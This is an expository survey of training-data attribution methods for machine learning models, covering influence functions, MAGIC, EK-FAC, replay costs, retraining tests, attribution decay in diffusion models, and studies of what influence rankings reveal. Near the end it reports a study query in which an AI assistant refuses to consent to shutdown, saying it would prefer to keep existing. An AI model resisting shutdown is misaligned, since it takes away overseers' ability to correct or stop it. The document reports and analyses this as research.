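Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of an example through the training steps, and MAGIC, a method from 2025, does this in reverse. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bergson* that the software first trains the model, saving its state along the way. It then works back from the query's loss at the end of training through every update, which gives the scores of all the training examples at once. MAGIC needs no simplified Hessian and doesn't assume that training has converged, but it has to go back through the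 training run separately for each query.

Going backwards through training requires the model's state at every step, and saving all of them would take too much disk space. For a run of N steps, the original scheme saves on the order of log N states and recomputes the others, so its computation grows with N log N. Quirke and colleagues add an alternative that saves about √N states but needs computation proportional only to N. For 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, the original scheme saves roughly 13 states and the alternative saves 100, but the original needs about 13 times as much computation. Each saved state of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 84 gigabytes if it holds the weights and the two running averages that the usual training algorithm keeps, with four bytes per number. A hundred states would take 8.4 terabytes.

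SOURCE, a method from 2024, needs only a handful of checkpoints. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each one.

A replay is only useful if it follows the original training algorithm. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the developer can recover the order of the data and the step sizes from the training log, but that earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent. Nearly all modern models use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to its past gradients. When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW in GPT-2, the rank correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by repeating the run rose from 0.48 to 0.84 in one setting. The developer therefore has to keep the details of the training algorithm as well as the data and the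 checkpoints.

### Retraining many times, or adjusting the finished model

Some methods need no gradients for individual training examples. To build datamodels, for example, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record what each one predicts for the query. They then fit a simple regression to estimate how the prediction depends on which examples were present, and each example's coefficient is its score. Once the models are trained, a new query takes little computation, because researchers only have to run it through each model and fit the regression again. But Chang and colleagues rule the method out for language-model pretraining because it requires too much computation.

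The Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over every possible subset of the data, is even less feasible to compute exactly. Doing so for 40 training examples would take about a trillion training runs.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) estimate how learning an output would change the model's loss on each training example, rather than how learning each example would change its loss on the output. This reversal makes sense for small changes because the influence formula gives the same number if the output and the example swap places. They train one copy of the finished model for ten steps towards the output and another for ten steps away from it, then rank all the training examples by how much the two copies' losses differ, with the largest difference first.

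A loss takes less computation than a gradient, but the method needs two full passes over the corpus for each output. Berdoz and colleagues call this impractical for industrial models. They tested the method only on small GPT-2-type models, trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia or 2 million tokens of literature. Their ranking ignores the direction of the difference, so it mixes supporting and opposing examples.

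### One-off costs and the cost of each query

| Approach | One-off work | Work for each new query | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative solution | none | up to thousands of gradient-sized steps, then a pass over the training data | some precision, because the solution is noisy |
| Gradient similarity | none | a pass over the training data | curvature |
| EK-FAC | two passes to fit the curvature | a pass over the training data, which many queries can share | curvature between layers |
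| Compressed gradients | a pass to fill the store and fit the curvature | a search of the store | detail in the gradients |
| Replay | saved states from the training run | a trip back through training | accuracy when an example's effect is far from linear |
| Datamodels | many full training runs | running the query through every model | a link to one particular model |
| Adjusting the finished model | a pass to estimate which parameters matter most | 20 training steps, then two passes over the training data | the sign of the influence |

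The best choice depends largely on how many queries there will be. A developer investigating one strange output can go through the training data once, keep only the scores and avoid compression. A company that wants to show a list of influential training examples beside every answer needs to store gradients.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that extra queries can add very little time when they share a pass. They scored 1,024 passages with a model of 410 million parameters on one A40 GPU, using compressed gradients and a simpler relative of EK-FAC. This took 54 seconds for one query and 55 seconds for sixteen.

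They also timed several methods on three models of different sizes. Each test used 64 queries and 512 training passages of 128 tokens, and ran on a single B200 GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory. The times exclude training and loading the model.

| Method | Software | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, compressed | dattri-LLM | 15 s | 50 s | 126 s |
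| TrackStar | Bergson | 34 s | 289 s | 368 s |
| EK-FAC, full | dattri-LLM | 17 s | 447 s | 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, full | Bergson | 171 s | 4,560 s | out of memory |
| SOURCE | Bergson | 846 s | 28,026 s | out of disk space |
| MAGIC | Bergson | 1,265 s | out of memory | out of memory |

The 512 passages contain about 65,000 tokens, less text than most novels. SOURCE took almost eight hours to attribute the Qwen model's predictions to them. The extra time only sometimes improves accuracy, as the retraining tests in the next section show.

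### What the current software can do

Bergson and dattri-LLM are free software libraries described in papers from 2026. Bergson, which comes mainly from the research group EleutherAI, contains the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, it can compute gradient similarity for models with up to 72 billion parameters, but full EK-FAC only up to 14 billion. Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method closest to a full replay that their budget allows.

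Liu and colleagues used their dattri-LLM library to run gradient similarity and compressed EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs. Much of the saving in computing resources comes from storing each layer's gradient either in full or as the two lists of factors that produce it, whichever is more efficient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a passage of 128 tokens, the full gradient has 16.8 million numbers, while the two lists have about one million in total. Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest rival in each test. They ran the comparison themselves, and part of the advantage over some rivals came from compression that those libraries didn't offer for the same method.

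Both libraries make attribution fairly practical for fine-tuning, a later, much shorter round of training that adapts a model to a particular use. Developers often fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, so the software needs to compute gradients only for those. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC in this way on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens. When Liu and colleagues trained every parameter instead, MAGIC ran out of memory at 1.5 billion parameters.

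Searching pretraining data still takes a lot of computation. In a short test with a 7-billion-parameter model on four H200 GPUs, dattri-LLM's compressed EK-FAC processed about 84 passages of 512 tokens a second. At that speed, the 160 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues searched would take about 43 days. A long job would probably run somewhat faster, because the test included fixed set-up work. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would take more than sixty times as long on the same hardware.

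### Who can run the calculation

All these methods need the training data. Most also need the model's weights to compute losses and gradients, and datamodels need the means to retrain the model many times. Replay methods also need intermediate checkpoints. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final version, and Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can therefore use replay methods on these models only for fine-tuning they do themselves. Open-weight developers often keep their pretraining data private too, so outsiders can't use any method to search it for influential passages. Developers of a few model families, including OLMo and Pythia, publish both weights and data, so anyone with enough hardware can study those models.

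A closed chatbot gives its users text and perhaps some probabilities. An outsider cannot use these to compute a gradient, make two adjusted copies of the model or find out which documents were in the training data. A researcher could search public text for similar passages, but similarity doesn't show influence. Training a substitute model on public data would allow the researcher to compute influence scores, but they would apply to the substitute rather than the chatbot.

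This limits what a person can check about an explanation. Suppose the bank shows the loan applicant the ten past loans with the highest scores. She can judge whether they resemble her case, and she may notice an error in one of them if the bank discloses enough detail. But she can't tell whether these ten really scored highest, whether the bank searched all 20,000 records or only a filtered selection, or whether a different amount of damping would have changed the list. To find out, she would need the model used to refuse her loan, its training records and the settings of the attribution software, and the bank is unlikely to give her other borrowers' files.

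An auditor with access to all of these could repeat the calculation for a small loan model on a laptop. To check a chatbot's list the same way, the auditor would also need either the budget to search the training corpus again or the developer's store of compressed gradients. An auditor who used the store would have to trust that the developer had filled it correctly, unless they recomputed a sample of its entries.

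## Retraining tests of whether the named examples matter

If the ten loans at the top of the bank's list pushed the model towards refusing the applicant, a model trained without them should predict refusal with less confidence. The standard test of faithfulness is to change the training data based on the influence scores, retrain the model, and compare the result with the one predicted from the scores.

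Removing any large batch of examples changes a model somewhat, so as a control, researchers also remove the same number of randomly chosen examples and retrain. If removing the top-ranked examples has no more effect than removing random ones, researchers have learned very little from the ranking.

### The linear datamodelling score

The usual measure of faithfulness is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) describe in *MAGIC*. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same number of examples. For each subset, they predict the loss on the query by adding up the scores of the missing examples, then train a model on the subset and measure the actual loss. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if the two orders match perfectly, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse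 of the other.

Suppose the bank had only four past loans, A to D, and the loss on the applicant's refusal was 0.36. The loans have influence scores of +0.04, +0.03, +0.01 and −0.02, so removing A should raise the loss to 0.40. The bank leaves out two loans at a time and retrains:

| Loans left out | Predicted loss | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.35 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 |
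| B and D | 0.37 | 2 | 0.38 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.41 | 3 | 0.44 | 4 |
| A and B | 0.43 | 4 | 0.41 | 3 |

Two of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2. With n subsets, the rank correlation is

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For the three-point line in the section on mathematics, leaving out one point at a time gives an LDS of −0.5, because the formula ranked (3, 6) last when it should have been first.

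The LDS has two limitations that matter for explanations. It doesn't measure whether the scores are the right size, so doubling every score in the example would still give an LDS of 0.8. It also uses random subsets, which consist mostly of unremarkable training examples, so a high LDS doesn't guarantee that the top of the list is right.

For that reason, some researchers remove the top-ranked examples themselves. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) describes this test on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs. The researchers removed the training images that TRAK ranked highest for a generated picture, retrained the generator, and ran it again from the same random seed. They concluded that the removed images had a significant effect on the picture.

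### Early results and the replies to them

Influence functions did well in early tests on simple models. Ilyas and Engstrom cite several studies, including Koh and Liang's, in which the estimates were nearly perfect when the loss had a single lowest point.

Results for deep networks were much less encouraging. Ilyas and Engstrom cite *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and later work as evidence that even the best methods gave estimates that typically correlated only moderately with the results of retraining.

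The replies differ on what went wrong. Bae and colleagues argued that the damped formula estimates a different quantity from the one retraining measures, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues blamed the randomness of training. Ilyas and Engstrom argued that the influence function works for neural networks but that earlier software never computed it accurately. They tested this by computing it exactly.

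### Near-exact predictions and their conditions

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, goes back through the whole training run. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly retrained it with a random 1% of the images missing. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for two older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while the older methods' predictions were so badly scaled that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

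These results hold for one training run. Every retrained model had the same starting parameters and was trained on its data in the same order as the original, so the missing images were the only difference. MAGIC uses the full details of that run, while TRAK and EK-FAC don't follow it step by step. Part of the gap probably comes from chance details of the run that TRAK and EK-FAC can't predict.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight has only a slightly larger effect on the output. Otherwise the output can change erratically with the weight, and no method that adds up scores can predict it. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines are not smooth. A developer can often find a smooth variant, though this may take some work. The simplest fix is to train for a few hundred steps and use the partly trained model as the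 starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because its formula extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. Its LDS was close to 1 with 1% removed and lower with 20% removed. Each query also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A company that wants explanations this faithful may therefore have to plan for them before it trains the model.

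Deng and colleagues set a harder test. They left one example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and measured the effect on the loss. A single example has a tiny effect compared with the 500 images in Ilyas and Engstrom's test, so small errors in the estimate matter more. Deng and colleagues' method, which accounts for the AdamW training algorithm but simplifies the curvature, gave these rank correlations with the true effects:

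| Model | Training data | Largest step size tested | Smallest step size tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | handwritten digits | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network | handwritten digits | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | instructions and responses | 0.28 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from estimating how the parameters would move. The method approximates a curve with a straight line at every step, and the approximation gets worse as the steps get larger. These errors accumulate until training ends. In the networks trained on digits, the method ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly, but it ranked examples from early in training much less accurately. A list that includes both early and late examples therefore combines weak and strong evidence, and readers can't tell from the scores which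 examples have the stronger evidence.

Deng and colleagues also derived a measure of each example's likely error that requires no retraining. In the digit networks, its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A developer could use a similar measure to flag the doubtful items on a list, although nobody has shown that it works for large language models.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the same examples

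Developers often want to know where a model's general habit comes from, not just a single output. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on instruction-response pairs. They used EK-FAC to rank the pairs by their influence on abstention, measured on 300 unanswerable questions.

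The lists looked sensible. One example that supposedly encouraged abstention paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal to give one for a fictional character. In one that supposedly discouraged abstention, a user asked whether the model knew two obscure pieces of music and got a confident comparison of them.

Luo and colleagues changed 2.5% of the data at a time, choosing equal numbers of examples from the two ends of the ranking. In some runs they deleted the chosen examples, in others they counted them twice, and in a third kind they kept the instructions but rewrote the responses, either to decline or to answer. All the runs used the same data order. For comparison, the researchers made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

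Deleting the named examples or counting them twice had weak, erratic effects on abstention, sometimes moving it in the wrong direction. Other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the same examples moved abstention strongly in the intended direction, and much more than rewriting random examples did.

They saw the same contrast when they repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the unaltered model scored 0.841, where a higher score is safer. Changing the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal most gave these scores:

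| Change to the examples | Top-ranked examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Responses rewritten to oppose refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the score less than removing random ones, when it should have lowered it more if the ranking predicted the effect of deletion. Counting the top-ranked examples twice should have raised the score but did not. The differences in those two rows are small enough to be noise, but a useful ranking should have produced larger ones. Even the ranking's advantage when examples were rewritten varied between tests. On another safety test, rewriting random examples lowered the score to 0.346, almost as far as the 0.334 from rewriting the top-ranked ones.

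Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranking finds examples where changing the response would change what the model learns. This is useful to a developer who wants to change the model, but it doesn't help much with explanation. A rewritten response is new training data, so its effect does not show that the original response produced the behaviour.

Rosser and Lee ran a similar test in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on about 25,000 documents and tried to trace seven of its habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the documents for each habit with several methods, including EK-FAC, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Removing these documents generally worked no better than removing random ones, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the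 documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such wording less.

The likely reason is that most of these habits were already in the model before fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned it only on coding problems, most of the habits still appeared, though some were weaker. An influence method ranks whatever data the developer supplies, so it will produce a top ten list of examples even if the behaviour came from earlier training data that nobody searched.

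They also ran a test in which they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on bad advice of this kind can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the model trained on the mixture did so 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 documents and retrained:

| How they chose the documents | Risky examples among those removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
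|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| A language model that read and scored each document | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The influence method found more of the bad examples than chance would, but the 1,751 it left in the data were enough to preserve most of the harm. Reading the documents worked much better, but that requires a developer who knows what to look for, as in this case. Influence scores would be more valuable when nobody knows what to look for, but the evidence from Rosser and Lee's seven habits is discouraging for those cases.

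### Disagreement between methods

Most people who receive an explanation don't have the budget for a retraining test, but they might hope that different methods at least list the same training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 models, produced by fine-tuning seven language models separately on five datasets. They used 1,000 documents for each model. Some methods compare gradients, while others compare the model's internal states, summaries of meaning from a separate model, or shared words.

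Rankings from methods that use gradients barely correlated with rankings from methods that compare meaning. Rankings from simple gradient similarity also barely correlated with those from an influence function that includes the Hessian.

Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test. They checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same kind of information. Among the other pairs, only those that combined a method based on shared words with one based on similarity of meaning exceeded 65%. Even these figures may overstate the agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so two exactly opposite rankings would count as perfect agreement.

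This experiment didn't include retraining to check the rankings, so it can't show which method is right, but it does show that a company's choice of method can determine which names appear on a list. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A loan applicant or musician who sees one list wouldn't know that another method had produced a different one.

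### How many examples must go before a decision changes

The applicant cares more about whether the bank would have approved her than about a 0.05 rise in the model's loss. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a yes-or-no prediction.

Their method estimates how much the predicted probability would change if each example were missing from the training data. It sorts the examples by this estimate and adds up the changes from the top until the total is enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose chance of default exceeds 50%, and the model puts the applicant's chance at 58%. If the top four records have estimated effects of −3, −3, −2 and −1 percentage points, removing the first three would bring her exactly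 to 50%, and removing all four would take her below it. An improved version then updates the model as if those records were gone, recalculates the effects and looks for a smaller set among them. It stops when it can't find one, after 2.3 rounds on average.

Yang and colleagues tested the improved version on simple text classifiers, for which influence estimates are fairly reliable. When it found a set, they removed the examples and retrained. These are the results for classifiers that use word counts:

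| Task | Predictions for which the method found a set | Predictions that flipped after retraining | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Opinions in tweets | 99% | 91% | 177 |

The method did worse with features from BERT, an older neural language model. With those features, it found a set for 90% of the tweet predictions, but only 68% flipped.

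In one case, removing a single training review reversed a prediction. The classifier had wrongly labeled as negative a review that praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". The removed review complained of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews share some words but express opposite opinions, so a critic of the system could fairly argue that the training review should not have determined how the other was classified.

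Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest decisions. For example, a teacher who thinks an automated system has marked a student's essay too harshly could dispute the few graded essays responsible. Similarly, if removing four records would turn the loan applicant's refusal into an approval and two of them contain errors, she has a specific complaint that the bank can check by correcting the records and retraining. This is a much stronger use of training examples than a list of scores, because it links the records to a consequence that matters to her and a test could prove her wrong.

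The argument is weaker when the records are accurate. A small set then suggests that the decision was fragile, but not that it was mistaken. Some fragile decisions are close to the threshold, although Yang and colleagues also found small sets for confident predictions. Several sets may flip the same prediction, and the one the software finds may not be the smallest or the most relevant. Failing to find a set also does not prove that a decision is secure. Many sets are too large to contest record by record, since few applicants could investigate 150 strangers' loans.

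### Attribution decay

A flipping set can be as large as necessary, but Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked how much an output can change when the training data loses just one image, or all the images by one artist. They studied diffusion models, which create a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. For each generated picture, they used the same noise to produce every version the model would have made without one image or one artist's work. They called the distance from the original to the most different version the counterfactual radius, which is small when no single removal makes much difference.

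Removing each training item by retraining would require a new model for every item. Dai and Gifford instead built a diffusion ensemble, a group of models trained separately on overlapping parts of the data. At each step, the ensemble averages its members' predictions. To remove an image, they switch off every member trained on it.

Dai and Gifford give each image its own combination of members so that they can remove one image without losing any others. With four members and two per image, there are six combinations. If one image goes to members 1 and 2, switching those off removes it completely. Every other image has a different pair, so it must have gone to at least one of members 3 and 4, which remain. Twenty members, with ten per image, would give 184,756 combinations, enough for every image in the largest dataset that Dai and Gifford used.

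The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images of digits, clothes, objects, faces and art. The average radius shrank as the datasets grew, roughly following a power law, which they called attribution decay. The decay appeared whether they compared pictures pixel by pixel or by content, and whether they removed one image, every photograph of one person or every work by one artist. The evidence on artists is thinner, since only two of the 24 ensembles tested removal by artist.

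Two of their pictures show the effect. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match in the data was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works changed the image substantially. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image closest to a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left it largely unchanged, so visual resemblance was a poor guide to what that image depended on.

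The radius shrinks on larger datasets, and not only because one image is a smaller share of them. Dai and Gifford kept the share constant by dividing the digit images into 96 blocks and removing one block at a time, and the radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell when they trained on larger datasets for the same number of passes through the data, and when the ensembles used text prompts.

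"Unattributable" usually means that a picture changes little rather than not at all. In a version with only black and white pixels, where an exact match was possible, 14 of 3,731 pictures (about 0.4%) stayed the same whatever the researchers removed. How small a change counts as none is a matter of judgement, and someone seeking payment might well choose a different threshold from a company.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to ordinary image generators. Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 conventional diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and again found a smaller radius with 1,024 images than with 256. So the effect isn't purely a product of the ensemble. But these models learned from at most 1,024 simple images, while commercial models learn from up to a billion. The test can't rule out that, at larger sizes, averaging over separately trained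 models dilutes the traces of a single image more than one large model would. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* that switching off members leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining without the artist would give. This would probably make the pictures differ more, so it doesn't seem to explain the decay.

The finding also describes averages. Dai and Gifford note that even models trained on about a billion images produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. An artist whose picture the model has copied may have a strong case regardless of the average.

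### When removing any one example changes nothing

In WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, MIT's press release on Dai and Gifford's attribution decay research, Dai argues that if the output stays the same whichever item is missing, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. The release says more broadly that data whose removal changes nothing "can't be said to be responsible for anything". Dai's claim is defensible if an item is responsible only when removing it alone would change the output, but the broader claim fails whenever several examples can have the same effect on the output.

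For example, if a committee votes seven to two to refuse a loan, no single member could have changed the result, but it would be odd to conclude that the votes had nothing to do with the refusal.

Murata and colleagues produced a case like this in an image generator. They kept a base model fixed and trained a separate add-on for each data source (four virtual artists and five invented characters). A fixed rule set how much of each add-on to use for a given prompt. To remove a source, they discarded its add-on. In every case they tested, this gave a result identical to a model built without that source from the start. They then added near-duplicates, or "twins", of two of the characters. The character stayed in the picture when they removed either twin and disappeared only when they removed both. Removing one twin also raised the loss on the picture by less than half as much as removing both.

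Removing either twin source alone would not stop the model from drawing the character, so a test that removes one source at a time would count neither as responsible. Removing both would leave the model unable to draw it. The sources were artificial and the system was designed for clean removal, but the same reasoning applies to any model with redundant data.

Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy also causes attribution decay. They conjecture that large datasets contain the same useful features many times, so a model that loses one source can learn them from others. If so, their results are better evidence that responsibility is widely spread than that it doesn't exist. They accept that their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups, and point out that most attribution methods are tested by removing many influential examples at once. They also suggest that removing duplicates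 from the training data might make outputs easier to attribute.

Retraining a model without any of an artist's own works can fail to reveal the artist's contribution if traces of those works remain elsewhere in the data. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai about David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called the case speculative, but said that a generator might still produce something like the painting if traces of it remained in the data. Yavuz's examples of such traces are parodies and glimpses of the painting, which exist because Hockney painted the original. Deleting Hockney's files therefore tests whether the model needed those files, which is a narrower question than whether Hockney's work contributed to the picture.

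The Shapley value deals with redundancy by sharing the credit. If either of two twins is enough to produce a character, whichever is added first contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, so each gets half the credit when averaged over both orders. Murata and colleagues could calculate Shapley values because their system makes it easy to remove any combination of sources. When they gave two suitable artists equal weight in a picture, the artists received equal credit on average.

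Another way is to name a group, but somebody has to choose its boundaries. Dai and Gifford observe that one can always correctly attribute an output to the entire training set, which is uninformative. A narrower group can be informative. If fifty nearly identical defaults led the bank's model to refuse the applicant, showing her one of them as the reason would mislead her as much as telling her that no past loan mattered. The bank could tell her that the model would have approved her without those fifty loans, a claim it could test by retraining the model without them.

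## What influence rankings have shown about training data

Researchers also use influence rankings to study the training data itself. They look for what the top-ranked examples have in common and infer what the model learned from them. Early studies used small classifiers and found faults that anyone could recognise once they were pointed out. Later studies of language models reached conclusions that were more interesting but harder to check.

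### Faults in small datasets

Koh and Liang trained a simple model on data from 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features for each, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten, three had returned. They then deliberately introduced a fault by deleting the records of 20 of the 21 children who had not. That left four children, three of whom had returned, and the retrained model made wrong predictions for many children in the test data.

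The influence ranking made the fault obvious. For one wrongly classified child, picked at random, the four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patient on the list. The child who had not returned to hospital supported the correct prediction, and the other three opposed it. The fault was harder to see in the model's weights, because 14 features had larger weights than the one that marks a patient as a child.

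This helps a developer find the problem but doesn't show how to fix it. Deleting the three opposing children's records would leave the model with only one child to learn from. The remedy is to collect more children's records, which Koh and Liang knew because they had deleted children's records from the training data themselves.

Koh and Liang also tested whether influence could help repair training data, using a simulation with a spam filter. They trained the filter on 4,147 emails after reversing the labels on a random 10%. They then scored each email by its influence on the filter's prediction for that same email. This score estimates how much worse the filter would do on an email if that email were left out of training. An email with a wrong label tends to score highly, because the other emails give the filter little reason to predict that label. They simulated a person checking emails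 from the highest score down and correcting the wrong labels. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest loss or checking them in random order.

Another of their experiments showed how much can depend on a few ambiguous examples. They altered training images for a classifier of dogs and fish, too slightly for a person to notice, then retrained the last layer of the network. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the prediction. Altering ten was enough for all but one of the 591. Altering a single picture that showed both a dog and a fish reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog. The model was less confident about that picture than about any other training image.

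### A shortcut in a language classifier

Koh and Liang had planted the faults in the hospital and spam data. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for a fault that nobody had planted. Their model judged whether one sentence follows from another. People write the sentence pairs that such models learn from, and their habits leave patterns, called annotation artefacts, that let a model guess the answer without understanding the sentences. Researchers already suspected that word overlap was one of these artefacts. If the second sentence mostly repeats words from the first, the model may assume that it follows.

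Han and colleagues trained the language model BERT on 10,000 pairs and first checked the rankings by retraining the model without some of the examples. Removing the 10% with the most supporting influence lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%.

Han and colleagues then examined a pair that the model had judged correctly, in which "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". A person would use their knowledge of active and passive verbs. But one of the top training examples supporting the model's prediction was the same sentence twice, "Because you're having fun." Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The top opposing examples also repeated many words, although their second sentences did not follow from the first. Han and colleagues suspected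 that the model had relied on word overlap to reach the right answer.

To measure this, they fitted a curve to the influence scores and word overlap of all the training examples. The curve gives one number per test pair, which is high if the most influential examples, both supporting and opposing, have unusually high overlap. The number averaged about 3.3 thousandths for 30 test pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first, compared with 0.65 thousandths for 50 ordinary pairs.

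The researchers also took pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first and added "not" to the second, so that it no longer followed. The number for word overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the number for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. The list changed as one would expect if the model used whichever shortcut was present in the sentences.

However, the number for word overlap was just as high when the model decided that the second sentence did not follow. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects the overlap either way. If so, overlap among the top examples can't explain why the model accepted one pair and rejected another. They warn that finding an artefact at the top of the list is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it. They did not retrain the model on data without the artefact to see whether it improved.

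One study compared influence rankings with a more familiar kind of explanation, which highlights the words that mattered most in the text being classified. The two were largely consistent for film reviews, where single words such as "awful" carry much of the meaning, but not for pairs of sentences. Highlighting can mark a word in each sentence but can't show how the sentences relate.

### More abstract influences in larger models

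*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compared models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, replying that it enjoys living and learning and would prefer to go on existing.

For the smaller model, all of the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One, about Israeli politics, argued that a government without a majority had "no right to continue existing". Another described Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to existing without a bishop. The top passages for the larger model shared few words with the query but had a similar theme. In the first, a spaceship's computer called Hal tells the crew that it is sorry they can't stay. In the second, a man close to dying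 of thirst in the desert encounters a snake.

The researchers conclude that larger models typically generalise at a more abstract level. The ranking doesn't show that the assistant learned from science fiction to want to survive. A fine-tuned model wrote the reply, but the researchers computed the scores on the pretrained model and searched only pretraining data, so any fine-tuning examples that taught the assistant to talk this way could not have appeared on the list. The theme is also the researchers' own description, and another reader might say that the passage about Hal ranks first because it is a conversation between people and a machine.

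Chang and colleagues point out that this study and similar later studies each covered fewer than 100 outputs. These studies are better for suggesting what a large model might do than for measuring how often it does it.

The researchers also found that some passages had far more influence than others, but that the total was spread over many passages. They take this as a sign that typical outputs do not come from memorising a few passages. A list of the ten most influential passages therefore leaves out most of what contributed to an output.

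A passage's influence also fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query. For example, if the model has to name the composer of a symphony, a passage that mentions the composer before the symphony would have very little influence. A person looking for evidence would consider it just as good as one that mentions the symphony first.

### Methods for reasoning and documents for facts

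A language model that solves a maths problem might be recalling an answer it has seen or applying a method it learned from other problems. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence rankings to distinguish between these possibilities. They studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million passages (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from across the pretraining data.

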